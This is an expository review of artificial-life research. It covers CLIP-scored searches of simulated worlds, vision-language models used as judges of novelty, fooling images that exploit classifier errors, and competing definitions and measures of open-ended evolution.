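Most of the searches described here use a model called CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pictures from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text. CLIP consists of two neural networks. One turns a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and the other turns a text into an embedding of the same length. A program can then compare a picture with a text, or with another picture, by their cosine similarity:

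s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and ‖a‖ is the length of a drawn as an arrow. The similarity is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96.

Each training step uses 32,768 picture-text pairs. The program calculates the similarity of every picture to every text, about 1.07 billion combinations, and adjusts both networks to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower that of the rest. The networks can match a picture of a dog to its own text better than to the 32,767 others only if they respond to whatever sets dogs apart, so pictures of dogs and sentences about dogs end up close together. Radford and colleagues first tried training a network to predict the exact words of each text, but that network learned much more slowly.

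In practice, even good matches score far below 1, because the embeddings of pictures and texts stay somewhat apart. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) compared ten famous artworks with their titles. The right title scored between 0.27 and 0.33, and a wrong one between 0.03 and 0.20. A picture of random noise scored between 0.12 and 0.18, so it matched some titles better than a real artwork with a different title did.

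### Three criteria for a simulated world

Kumar and colleagues built CLIP into a method called ASAL, short for Automated Search for Artificial Life. It first appeared in 2024, and Kumar and colleagues published the journal version in 2025. The program draws the state of a world as a picture and embeds it. If I(θ, T) is the embedding of world θ at step T, the three criteria are:

- **Match to a prompt.** The search looks for the world with the highest average of s( I(θ, T), text(T) ), where text(T) is the embedding of the description that the researcher wants the world to fit at step T.
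- **Novelty over time.** For each step T, the program finds the most similar earlier picture from the same world. The search looks for the world with the lowest average of max over T′ < T of s( I(θ, T), I(θ, T′) ).
- **Distance between worlds.** For each world in a set, the program finds the most similar other world. The search looks for the set with the lowest average of max over θ′ ≠ θ of s( I(θ, T), I(θ′, T) ).

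Only the prompt-matching criterion needs a model that handles text. The novelty criterion resembles novelty search, except that its archive consists of earlier states of the same world.

### Searching for a description

In Lenia, Boids and Particle Life, Kumar and colleagues scored the last frame of each run against a single prompt. The program tried 16 candidates in each of 10,000 rounds, or 160,000 rollouts per prompt. Sakana AI, the company where several of the researchers work, shows results for "a self-replicating pattern" in Lenia and "cell division" in Particle Life. Replication and division happen over time, so a single frame cannot show either. A world can score well if its last frame looks like dividing cells, whatever happened before. Sakana AI concedes that text descriptions alone do not yet produce "truly fascinating worlds".

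The researchers also tried sequences of prompts in neural cellular automata. For "one cell" followed by "two cells", they found a rule that makes a cell split in two, and it also worked from a different starting state. They interpret this as a rule for self-replication. The score alone could not show that, because it would be just as high if the second cell grew out of empty space, but anyone watching the run can see the split.

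Kumar and colleagues also used the prompt score to measure how the number of particles affects what emerges in Particle Life. When they searched for "a caterpillar", they found one only with at least 1,000 particles. They connect this with the physicist Philip Anderson's observation that "more is different", meaning that large systems do things small ones can't. A simpler explanation is that a few hundred dots may be too few to draw a recognisable caterpillar, even if they move like one, and the score can't distinguish this from a missing behaviour.

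The embedding's rate of change may also help researchers choose the rollout length. In a Lenia run, the embedding stopped changing when the world appeared to settle, so a program could end a run based on that rate.

### Frozen, flickering and noisy worlds

To apply the novelty criterion, the program takes 32 frames from a run of 2,048 steps. The first frame has no past, which leaves 31 comparisons. Some simple worlds show how the criterion works:

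- **A frozen world** shows the same picture every time. Every similarity is 1, so the average is 1, the worst possible score.
- **A two-state oscillator** alternates between pictures A and B. Suppose their similarity is 0.9. When the second of them first appears, it scores 0.9, but the other 30 frames have exact copies in the past and score 1. The average is 30.9/31, or 0.997. Even if A and B had nothing in common, it would be 0.97. If the frames are evenly spaced, they are 64 steps apart and always catch the oscillator in the same state, so the average is 1.
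- **A world of static** shows a fresh random pattern in every frame. With raw pixels, where a live cell counts as 1 and a dead cell as 0, two patterns with half their cells live have a similarity of about 0.5. That is an excellent score. Two frames with 200 live cells each, 180 of them in the same places, have a similarity of 0.9, so a world with lasting structures would lose to static. If an image model gives all static nearly the same embedding, with similarities of 0.98, say, then static scores almost as badly as a frozen world.

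Kumar and colleagues offer some evidence that embeddings help in this way. They plotted how three worlds moved through CLIP's embedding space during a run. The world that scored best on pixels converged, while the one that scored best on CLIP spread out even more than the Game of Life. This suggests that scoring on pixels rewards changes that hardly affect CLIP's embeddings. But the plot uses CLIP's own measure, on which a world chosen by CLIP was bound to do well, so it doesn't show that CLIP's scores are right.

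The criterion can also reward a world that does only one thing slowly. A stain that spreads across the grid and looks different in each of the 32 frames would score well, even if it stopped for good at the end of the run. The criterion could also score a world of gliders much like a frozen one, because two frames that each contain only a glider differ in very few cells and their embeddings may be almost the same.

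### The Game of Life in the top five percent

The search of all 262,144 Life-like worlds used this novelty criterion and ranked the Game of Life in the top 5 percent. The highest-scoring worlds neither settled down nor exploded, and they lay close together on a map of the final frames' embeddings.

The Game of Life is known to be rich, so its place in the top 5 percent is reassuring, but that group contains about 13,100 of the 262,144 worlds, and a random ranking would put the Game of Life there one time in 20. A stronger test would check how the criterion ranks many rules that people already consider interesting or dull.

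Sakana AI describes some of the discovered rules as "more open-ended and expressive" than the Game of Life. The scores show only that, as measured by CLIP, images of these rules kept changing more than images of the Game of Life. People learned how expressive the Game of Life is by building glider guns and computers in it from carefully arranged starting patterns. The search used random starting patterns on a 64-by-64 grid, so it would not reveal whether a computer could be built in any of the rules.

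Kumar and colleagues did not run this search in their other main substrates. They excluded Lenia and Boids because preliminary experiments hinted that novelty was hard to sustain there, and neural cellular automata because they suspected that these were too expressive and might not produce meaningful structure. A rule that can draw almost anything could presumably satisfy the criterion by producing a series of unrelated pictures, so the criterion relies on the substrate to exclude such cases. The published result covers only Life-like worlds, though Sakana AI also shows examples from a version of Particle Life in which particles can change colour.

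### Choosing the image model

Kumar and colleagues used the distance between worlds to collect varied examples from Lenia and Boids. The Boids collection included flocking, which they had not specified as a target, and birds that formed snakes and circles. Many of the Lenia patterns were new and looked like cells or bacteria.

The researchers then repeated this search with other measures of similarity, replacing CLIP with either DINOv2, the image model that PBT-NCA uses, or raw pixels. CLIP and DINOv2 both produced collections that looked clearly more varied than those from pixels, and CLIP seemed slightly better than DINOv2. But the researchers judged this by eye and compared the measures only for this criterion. The advantage over pixels is plausible, since comparing pixels also fails on static, but the slight preference for CLIP could easily depend on who was looking. Etcheverry and colleagues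 at least recorded one person's choices when they tested which features matched human judgement, and the same test would have taken little effort here.

### A second model that proposes the targets

A fixed prompt can't take advantage of anything unexpected that appears during the search. Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, tried to solve this with ASAL++, in which a second model writes new prompts:

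1. A person writes the first prompt, and ASAL searches Lenia for a world that matches it.
2. Gemma-3, a small open model, receives a video of that world and proposes the next prompt.
3. ASAL searches for a match to the new prompt, starting from the world it has just found.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the program has worked through eight rounds.

In one strategy, called evolved supervised targets, the world has to match only the newest prompt. In the other, evolved temporal targets, a single run has to match all the prompts so far in order. Baid and colleagues tested both with nine starting prompts, including "a microbe" and "a pepperoni pizza". They scored each world by 1 minus its similarity to its own past, so higher is better:

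| Measure | Newest prompt only | All prompts in order |
|---|---|---|
| Average novelty score | 0.052 ± 0.002 | 0.049 ± 0.002 |
| Change from first world to last | +0.009 ± 0.004 | +0.002 ± 0.004 |
| Starting prompts with an increase | 7 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

Baid and colleagues conclude that matching only the newest prompt gives more novelty, while matching all of them gives more coherent sequences. One sequence went from a microbe to clusters of microbes to microbes that move. The evidence for the difference in novelty is weak, since the difference of 0.003 is about as large as its uncertainty. The gain of 0.009 is more convincing, but by the last round the search had run for 16,000 steps, compared with 2,000 for the first world. Plain ASAL with a single prompt and 16,000 steps would have been a fairer comparison.

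The second model also tended to use biological terms, such as "pulsating bioluminescence", which it suggested after the pizza. In the sequence that began with a flower, it repeated the word "fragment" in the last four rounds. Some worlds also lost all activity, especially when they had to match every prompt.

*TerraLingua* (2026) objects that systems which prompt foundation models (large networks trained on broad data for many uses) to explore contain "an explicit agenda" and do not let novelty emerge by itself. The objection applies to ASAL++, but a hand-written score has an agenda too. Anyone can read the agenda in a formula, whereas Baid and colleagues discovered the bias towards biology only by running the system.

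### Asking a model what is interesting

The idea of directly asking a model for its judgement comes from work on training AI agents. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argue that every formula for interestingness is prone to some version of Goodhart's law. They propose using a language model instead, because people constantly write about what interests or bores them and the model has learned from that writing.

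They tested this in Crafter, a game like a two-dimensional Minecraft, with 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones and 1,023 that were impossible for the agent. GPT-3 received a list of tasks the agent already did well and marked others as interesting or boring. The program then made the agent a thousand times less likely to practise a boring task. These are the medians over ten runs:

| How the program chose tasks | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned |
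|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By recent progress | 55 | 9 |
| By recent progress, with GPT-3's judgement | 82 | 14 |

The model's judgement clearly helped, working almost as well as the correct labels. But Zhang and colleagues had decided beforehand which tasks were interesting, and the boring ones were repetitions, such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood. The result shows that GPT-3 could recognise repetitive tasks, which is much easier than recognising an unfamiliar form of life. The list of tasks was also fixed, so no search was generating new tasks that exploited the model's mistakes. In a later system, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a model invents the tasks and then compares each with similar stored ones to decide whether it is interestingly new.

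### Picbreeder with models as users

Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced its human users with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each session, an agent received 100 images from the shared archive and either chose one to breed from or started afresh. It then selected parents from 15 images at a time for 20 generations and published one image. The researchers ran 2,000 sessions from each of six random seeds for every setting. They varied three things:

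- the share of selections that a random choice replaced;
- how much of the session's history the agent received;
- the number of personalities, which were short descriptions such as a liking for images that evoke campfire smoke.

To measure visual coverage, a program picks 100 images that lie far apart in an embedding space, then finds the largest distance from any image in the archive to the nearest of those 100. A larger distance means a more varied archive. Semantic coverage applies the same calculation to one-sentence captions that Gemini wrote for the images. The match to nouns measures how well the archive depicts 1,824 common things.

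| Who chose the images | Match to nouns | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human users | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| Random choice throughout | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Gemini, standard settings | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Gemini, a quarter of selections random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| Gemini, no history | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 |
| Gemini, full history | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 |
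| Gemini, 10 personalities | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 |
| Gemini, 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |

With standard settings, the archive was hardly more varied than one produced by random choice, though its images were more recognisable. Agents without history often published the same image repeatedly. Agents with full history did better, but they had also been told to publish something new, which may explain the gain.

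With 1,000 personalities, semantic coverage was 0.004 higher than that of the human archive, a difference smaller than the standard error of 0.013. Visual coverage was still lower. Between 10 and 20 percent of the images in these archives were busy, uninterpretable patterns, mostly grey, which were almost absent from the other settings. Earle and colleagues compare them to adversarial attacks, which are inputs that exploit a network's errors.

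These meaningless patterns may have raised the score, because Gemini writes a caption for every image. At 10 to 20 percent of an archive of 2,000 images, they would number 200 to 400, more than the 100 representatives that the program picks. If their captions differ widely, these patterns alone could determine the semantic coverage. The researchers suggest captioning each image several times to see whether the descriptions agree, which would help show whether meaningless patterns raised the score.

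The agents were also instructed to evolve images that resemble familiar objects, whereas human users could breed whatever they liked. Even so, the agents often got stuck on similar images. One whose personality sought the red of terracotta filled part of an archive with nearly identical red squares, and others kept publishing soda cans seen from above. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept returning to mushrooms. Such judges are fast, but a run with full history and about as many images as the human archive costs around 10,000 dollars, or roughly a dollar per published image.

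The researchers got a more encouraging result when they examined the network behind a skull from one of these experiments. Small changes to its weights altered the picture fairly smoothly, although no single weight opened the mouth. Small changes to the skull network that Kumar, Clune and colleagues trained by gradient descent did not alter its picture as smoothly.

### Fooling images

The uninterpretable patterns in Earle and colleagues' work had a precedent. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used the same type of picture-drawing network as Picbreeder, but with an image classifier instead of people to select the pictures. The classifier had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and for each category the program kept the image that the classifier labelled with the most confidence. People had bred recognisable pictures with such networks,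 and the researchers hoped that selection by the classifier would also produce them.

After 5,000 generations, the classifier's median confidence was 88 percent, about the same as for real photographs. Many images scored above 99.99 percent, yet people could not recognise most of them. The "starfish", for example, had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water but not the animal's shape. A classifier only has to learn what separates one category from the others, so an image with those features can score highly without looking like the object. Repeating a feature many times often raised the confidence a little further.

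Nguyen and colleagues tried two repairs:

- **Retraining.** They added the fooling images to the training data as a category of their own. When they ran the search against the retrained photograph classifier, the median confidence fell from 88 to 12 percent. But the classifier also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images in the new category, so as a judge it would have rejected most of what people had found. With a classifier of handwritten digits, 15 rounds of retraining did not help at all.
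- **Combining judges.** They averaged the confidence of three different networks. After 4,000 generations, the search had still found images with at least 90 percent confidence in 231 of the 1,000 categories.

Some of the evolved images that the classifier selected did resemble their category, and a university art museum accepted a group of them for a competition. *Hierarchical Behavioral Repertoires with Unsupervised Descriptors* (2018) describes a related system by the same team, the Innovation Engine, which produced recognisable strawberries and doughnuts.

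CLIP learned from far more varied data than those classifiers, but it has the same weakness. Freiberger and colleagues found images that people see as meaningless or unrelated to the titles of famous artworks, but that CLIP scores as better matches for those titles than the artworks themselves.

### Whether a model can stand in for a person

Kumar and colleagues describe CLIP's representations as a proxy for a human observer's, and cite studies finding that such models often represent images much as people do. *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* (2026) credits ASAL with showing that foundation models can serve as "evaluation oracles" for artificial life. That overstates the result, because the ASAL paper reports no comparison between its scores and independent human ratings.

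A model could agree with people about nearly every picture and still be wrong about the few it scores highest, which are the ones a search returns. This may explain why language models did well in Crafter, where they judged a fixed list, while Nguyen and colleagues' classifiers did badly on images that a search had produced to score highly with them.

Lenia can't draw arbitrary pictures, but that limit may not do much to keep an ASAL search there from reaching images that fool CLIP. When Nguyen and colleagues evolved fooling images pixel by pixel, the classifier's median confidence was only 22 percent after 20,000 generations. With picture-drawing networks, which favour symmetry and repetition, it reached 88 percent after 5,000 generations. Symmetry and repetition are also common in Lenia. Still, nobody has shown that ASAL's discoveries are fooling images, and several of the published ones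 plainly resemble their prompts.

How much these errors matter depends on how the researcher uses the scores. Someone who uses CLIP to narrow 262,144 worlds to a few hundred, and then watches those, wastes little time on worlds that CLIP overrated. An unattended search that breeds from the highest scorers for thousands of rounds can go far in the wrong direction. In both cases, the researcher misses worlds that behave remarkably but look dull in still images. Kumar and colleagues and Baid and colleagues both suggest using models that process video, which might find some of these worlds.

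Earle and colleagues call for studies with human judges. In one useful design, people would rate two sets of worlds without knowing the model's scores, one set drawn at random and the other taken from the end of a long search. If the model's scores matched people's ratings for the random worlds but not for the selected ones, the search would be exploiting the model's errors.

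## Open-endedness as the measure of success

Some artificial-life researchers call a simulation a success if it keeps producing new kinds of organism, a quality they call open-endedness. They set the organisms no goal and let whatever copies itself spread, rather than having people or vision-language models judge individual patterns and breeding from the ones they prefer. Researchers have spent about thirty years trying to define and measure open-endedness. ASAL's novelty criterion is one attempt, based on pictures. Many others start from a record of when each organism existed.

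### Worlds without a fitness function

The classic example is Tierra, which Thomas Ray introduced in 1991. Its organisms are short machine-code programs that copy themselves within a computer's memory, and Ray wrote the first one by hand. Channon and Damper explain in *Perpetuating evolutionary emergence* that random errors change the programs' code, and that the system frees memory by deleting the oldest programs, with a bias against those that cause errors. Otherwise, a program spreads if it gets itself copied by any means.

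Ray did not specify any of the behaviours that emerged. Some programs dropped almost half their code and reproduced by running a neighbour's copying routine. Hosts became immune to these parasites, and the parasites then overcame the immunity. Some hosts became "hyper-parasites", which made a parasite copy the host's code instead of its own.

Channon and Damper were less impressed after they examined Ray's original program. Flipping one bit produces a parasite, and flipping another produces a host that is both immune and a hyper-parasite. Evolution may have taken a different route, but the famous ecology was only two small mutations away from Ray's program. Tierra later stopped producing significant innovations. *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)* (Taylor, 2020) traces the start of research on open-ended evolution to this stalling in Tierra and other evolving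 systems.

In Avida, a later system, experimenters can also reward self-copying programs for performing tasks. Ofria did this with the organisms that stopped replicating when tested. Survival still depends on replication, but experimenters reintroduce some of their own preferences when they choose the tasks.

Flow-Lenia is a more recent case. In the runs where the rule's parameters travel with the matter, Plantec and colleagues treat each distinct set of parameters as a species. The basic version starts with 64 patches of matter, each with its own random parameters, and runs for 500,000 steps. The program occasionally alters the parameters in a random 10-by-10 square of cells, which serves as a mutation. Since matter is conserved, a species can grow only at the expense of others. Some species spread and others died out, and a plot of the parameters over time branches like a family tree.

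### Counting evolutionary activity

Mark Bedau and Norman Packard based their measure of such runs on the idea that an innovation matters if it lasts and stays in use. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, first choose what to track, such as genotypes, and call these the components. Each component i has a counter, aᵢ, which rises by 1 for every time step in which the component exists. If the component dies out, its counter no longer contributes. At time t, four numbers summarise the run:

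- **Diversity**, D(t), is the number of components present.
- **Total activity**, A(t), is the sum of their counters.
- **Mean activity** is A(t) / D(t).
- **New activity** is the sum of the counters that lie between two limits, a₀ and a₁, divided by D(t).

Here is a small run with four genotypes:

| Genotype | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
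| B | 1 | 2 | – | – | – |
| C | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| D | – | – | – | – | 1 |
| Total activity | 2 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 10 |

At step 5 the diversity is 3 and the mean activity is 10/3, or 3.33. If the limits for new activity are 3 and 4, only C falls within that range, so new activity is 4/3, or 1.33. A is too old to count as new, and D has not lasted long enough to count as useful.

A genotype can also last by luck. To measure how much activity luck produces, Bedau and colleagues give each run a neutral shadow, which is a control population. When an organism is born in the real run, a randomly chosen shadow organism reproduces with the same mutation rate, and when one dies, a randomly chosen shadow organism dies too. Because these choices are random, being well adapted does not help a shadow genotype last.

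Suppose the shadow has three genotypes at step 5, with counters of 2, 2 and 1. Its mean activity is 1.67, and subtracting this from 3.33 leaves 1.67, the part that selection may explain. The shadow also helps set the limits for new activity. The researchers centre these limits on the count that is equally common in the real run and the shadow, because higher counts suggest that selection kept the genotype alive.

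### Echo and the fossil record

Bedau and colleagues sort evolving systems into three classes, after subtracting the shadow's activity where there is a shadow:

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bounded | Zero | Zero | Neutral shadows |
| 2 | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Some runs of Echo |
| 3 | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | The fossil record |

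Echo is John Holland's model of agents that fight, trade and mate. The researchers varied its mutation rate and two other settings over their whole workable range, and every run fell into class 1 or 2. Two collections of fossil data, one covering 7,111 families of organisms and the other 3,358 families of marine animals, fell into class 3. The researchers suspected that no artificial system of the time belonged in class 3, and offered the classes as an "objective, quantitative test of success".

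A quantity counts as "unbounded" here only if it keeps growing at least in proportion to time, so diversity that grew for ever as the square root of time would count as bounded. No finite record can prove that either kind of growth will continue. The fossil record also has no shadow model for comparison, so Bedau and colleagues assume that a family had to be well adapted to leave fossils at all. They acknowledge that more fossils are available from recent periods than from older ones, which can make diversity seem to grow faster than it did.

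They call another weakness the "emergence problem". Researchers have to choose which components to count before they start, so the statistics do not directly register a new kind of component. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) adds that a component can acquire a new function. A gene's counter would rise by 1 per step whether the gene kept its old function or gained a new one.

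### Channon's refinement

Channon, in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, applied the test to Geb, a world of at most 400 agents on a 20-by-20 grid. Evolving neural networks control when the agents turn, move, mate and kill, and there is no fitness function. The components are parts of the genetic rules that build these networks. A world this small can't have unbounded diversity, but total activity can also grow without limit if mean activity does, and Channon counts this as class 3. Geb passed, and Channon calls it the first autonomous artificial system to do so.

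Channon then found two faults in the test. First, if diversity is bounded, a single component that never dies out is enough to make mean activity grow forever, so Channon also required the median to grow. Second, after millions of steps of random selection, the shadow population no longer resembled the real one, so it could not show how chance alone would have affected the real population.

The revised test resets the shadow to match the real population every 1,000 steps. At the end of each interval, it changes each component's counter as follows:

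change = (1 if the component is in the real run, otherwise 0) − (1 if it is in the shadow, otherwise 0)

If a rule survives ten intervals in the real run but random selection eliminates it from the shadow in four of them, its counter rises by 4 instead of 10. A component with no effect on survival should be as likely to lose points as to gain them. No counter in Channon's runs fell as low as −30, so Channon treated a counter of 30 as evidence that a component was useful.

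Geb passed the test again, with a growing median. Of the 20 runs, three effectively died out and two stagnated, which Channon blames on the small population. Adam Stout and Lee Spector tried to build systems that pass the test without being lifelike, but Channon reports that they failed. Their failure is a good sign for the test, though another such system might still pass.

It is much harder to say which behaviours evolved in Geb. In the first dominant species, agents turned in tight circles while trying to mate and kill. Later "rebels" turned to face these agents and attacked them. After that, Channon found the networks too complicated to understand and could seldom identify new behaviour by watching. The statistics suggest that useful rules kept accumulating, but nobody knows what most of them did. Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues note in *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*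 (2016) that the few models to pass the test fall far short of nature's diversity and complexity, which raises doubts about the test.

### Activity in Flow-Lenia

Plantec and colleagues used two other versions of the counter. In the count-based version, a species' counter rises at each step by the species' mass. A frozen world then gets the highest possible score. If no species dies out, total activity grows by the total mass at every step, and extinctions can only lower the score.

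The non-neutral version, which Alastair Droop and Simon Hickinbotham developed, gives no credit for standing still. A counter rises only when the species' share of the mass, ρ, has increased:

change = M · (ρ(t) − ρ(t − 1))²

A frozen world scores zero on this measure, but the score of a world that repeats itself can grow without limit. If two species keep swapping shares of 40 and 60 percent, each swap raises one species' share by 20 percentage points and adds 0.04M to total activity, even though nothing new happens.

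The researchers compared the basic world with two variants. In one, the program regularly removed matter and added new random creatures. In the other, matter decayed and creatures had to find food. They expected both changes to encourage evolution, and both variants did show more activity than the basic world. But the total mass could change in the variants, and dividing activity by mass reversed the order. They conclude that whether common predictions about what drives evolution hold depends heavily on how a model implements the conditions.

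The researchers also doubt their definition of a species. Two sets of parameters that differ by a tiny amount count as different species even if the creatures behave identically, and some stable creatures contain matter with several sets of parameters. They suggest that clusters of similar parameters might be better units.

They don't report a neutral shadow run. As evidence of competition, they note that the number of species rose less than proportionally with the mutation rate. But room on the grid is limited, so species that replaced one another at random would probably show the same pattern. A shadow run could distinguish between the two explanations.

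### The four MODES measures

Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, in *The MODES Toolbox*, take a different approach and measure several signs of open-endedness separately. Most mutants soon disappear, so the program first filters out organisms whose lineages do not persist for a set number of generations. It can do this from the family tree, without a shadow run. *The MODES Toolbox* then distinguishes four qualities:

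- **Change potential:** whether the set of lasting types keeps changing.
- **Novelty potential:** whether types appear that the run has never produced before.
- **Complexity potential:** whether the organisms become more complex.
- **Ecological potential:** whether the world supports a variety of types at the same time.

Scoring change, novelty and ecology separately reveals differences that a single total could hide. For example, a world that cycles through the same three types forever has change but no novelty, while one in which each new type wipes out the last has both but little ecology.

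High scores can still have a trivial cause. In *Open-Ended Evolution*, Taylor, Bedau and colleagues report an example that Channon gave at a 2015 workshop. If selection favours longer strings of bits, longer strings will keep evolving, each new and better adapted than the last. Such a world would presumably score well on change and novelty. MODES also requires the researcher to decide what makes two organisms the same type and how to measure complexity, so it does not entirely avoid the emergence problem.

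### Novelty relative to a model

*On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) reports that the field has no agreed standard measure of open-endedness. One reason is that researchers define the term differently. Banzhaf and colleagues found four common definitions: endless novelty, evolution without bounds, endless growth in complexity, and the essence of life. They consider endless novelty necessary but not sufficient, and endless growth in complexity sufficient but not necessary.

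Their own definition starts from the observer's model, meaning the description of the system that the observer is using. A meta-model describes the kinds of things that such a model may contain. They distinguish three types of novelty:

- **Variation** fits within the current model.
- **Innovation** requires a change to the model.
- **Emergence** requires a change to the meta-model.

Suppose an observer of Tierra starts with a model in which every program copies itself. A slightly shorter program is a variation. A parasite is an innovation, because the observer has to add to the model programs that depend on others for copying. If groups of programs began to reproduce as units, that would be emergence, because the observer would have to add a new level of organisation.

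Banzhaf and colleagues think novelty makes no sense without a model, so they accept that the appearance of parasites can count as an innovation for one observer and a variation for another whose model already includes them. Two researchers therefore have to agree on a model before they can compare their systems.

### Novelty that an observer can learn

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, also rely on an observer, but one who keeps learning. The system produces a sequence of artefacts, which could be organisms, pictures or designs. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artefact T after studying the first t artefacts, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

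- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- **Learnability:** whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

In an open-ended system, an observer who stops studying will always meet something harder to predict later, but studying for longer improves the observer's predictions. If a system keeps designing new aircraft, a mouse can learn nothing from the designs, and a far more advanced alien may find nothing new in them. An engineering student may find them both new and learnable.

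The definition excludes television static, which novelty search can reward indefinitely. Once the observer has learned how often each kind of dot appears, later static is no harder to predict than earlier static, so it is not novel. The definition also excludes repeated switching between random, unrelated channels. Each channel may be new, but the earlier ones don't help the observer predict the next, so the sequence is not learnable.

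However, a random walk passes. Imagine a point that moves one unit left or right at each step, with equal probability. The observer's best guess is that it will be wherever it was last seen, and the average squared error of that guess equals the number of steps since then:

E[ℓ(t, T)] = T − t

The observer's average error grows with T, the step being predicted, which satisfies the novelty condition. It shrinks as t, the last step observed, increases, which satisfies learnability. In predicting step 20, the average error is 10 after watching until step 10 and 3 after watching until step 17. A single jittering point is therefore open-ended for this observer.

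Hughes and colleagues could reply that they let the observer choose which features are worth predicting, and few people would choose the position of a wandering point. But then the two conditions still depend on the observer's taste to rule out dull systems.

They also allow open-endedness to be temporary. AdA, an agent that learned to solve a huge range of tasks in a simulated 3D world, stopped producing much novelty after about a month of training, so they call it open-ended with a horizon of one month. Researchers can check a claim with a time limit, but they can't observe an endless run.

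### The information that better results require

In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object that a system such as the random walk can produce novel and learnable results without getting better at anything. Their definition applies to bandits, simple decision problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward. They call an environment open-ended if the agent can keep improving and keeps needing more information to do so.

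They call the information needed for a reward level ρ its bit-equivalent:

B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) for which the average reward is at least ρ

Here θ stands for the hidden facts about the environment, A is the agent's action, and I(θ; A) measures how much the action depends on those facts. The environment is open-ended if some agent can make the average bit-equivalent of its rewards grow in proportion to time.

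A row of eight slot machines is not open-ended, because specifying the best one takes at most three bits. Once the agent knows which machine is best, learning more about the other seven has no value. Even an infinite row is not open-ended if the machines' average payouts are independent draws from the same distribution, because the useful information then grows no faster than the logarithm of time.

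Zhu and Van Roy also construct an environment that passes. It has an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value drawn from a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. The agent turns on any finite number of them and receives the sum of their values, plus noise. Only about 16 percent of the switches have a positive value, so turning on more at random tends to lower the total. The agent can always do better by finding more switches with positive values, but it has to learn which they are.

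This definition excludes novelty that serves no purpose, but it needs a reward, which Tierra and Flow-Lenia do not have. A researcher could use reproductive success as the reward. But the switches keep their values forever, whereas hosts and parasites keep changing each other's conditions for survival.

### Hintze's simple system

In 2019 Arend Hintze tested the field's definitions by building a very simple world that, he argued, met every requirement researchers had proposed for open-ended evolution. As Taylor describes it, each agent starts at the centre of a grid and follows a genome made of three instructions: left, right and forward. It earns points for every square it crosses, but agents that cross the same square share the reward. If four agents cross a square, for example, each might get a quarter of a point instead of a whole one.

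Hintze's agents gain by going where others do not. He measured complexity as the compressed size of a genome, and diversity as the number of single-symbol edits needed to turn a genome from one run into a genome from another. Both measures grew exponentially. Yet the agents only traced longer and more varied paths, and Hintze found the behaviour underwhelming. He concluded that the field needs better definitions of complexity and diversity, and should stop pursuing open-endedness for its own sake.

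The complexity score is easy to raise, because a longer genome can score higher even if the extra instructions are random. A random choice among three instructions carries about 1.58 bits, so 1,000 random instructions compress to about 1,580 bits at best, and 2,000 to about 3,160. Raising the score this way resembles Channon's example of selection for longer strings.

Taylor disputes that the system meets every requirement, but the main reply is that complexity and continuing innovation are different goals. Tierra produced complex and diverse programs but then stalled, and researchers want to explain why.

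Taylor's *Routes to Open-Endedness in Evolutionary Systems* distinguishes three kinds of open-endedness: exploratory, expansive and transformational. Exploratory novelty stays within the possibilities the system already has, while the other two kinds add new ones.

Taylor places Hintze's world in the exploratory group. Each gene directly specifies a move, so no mutation can give an agent a new kind of action. The other agents affect how many points a path earns, but the scoring formula, the meaning of the genes and the way genomes mutate stay fixed. Taylor contrasts this with Sims's block creatures, whose behaviour arises from how their bodies interact with simulated physics.

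The reply explains well why Hintze's world is dull. It also supports part of Hintze's complaint, since growth in complexity and diversity did not separate this world from a richer one. Taylor's distinction does, but someone has to judge whether a novelty has opened up new possibilities, and that depends on how they describe the earlier possibilities.

### The argument against fixed measures

Susan Stepney, who helped to write the definition based on models, and Simon Hickinbotham have argued that no measure fixed in advance can keep up with an open-ended system. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

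1. Every measure depends on a model of the system, which determines what the measure counts.
2. An open-ended system eventually produces something outside that model.
3. A measure cannot register what its model leaves out.
4. Any fixed measure will therefore eventually miss some of the novelty that makes the system open-ended.
5. Researchers should therefore try to understand how the novelty arises, and develop new measures as they go, instead of only trying to quantify it.

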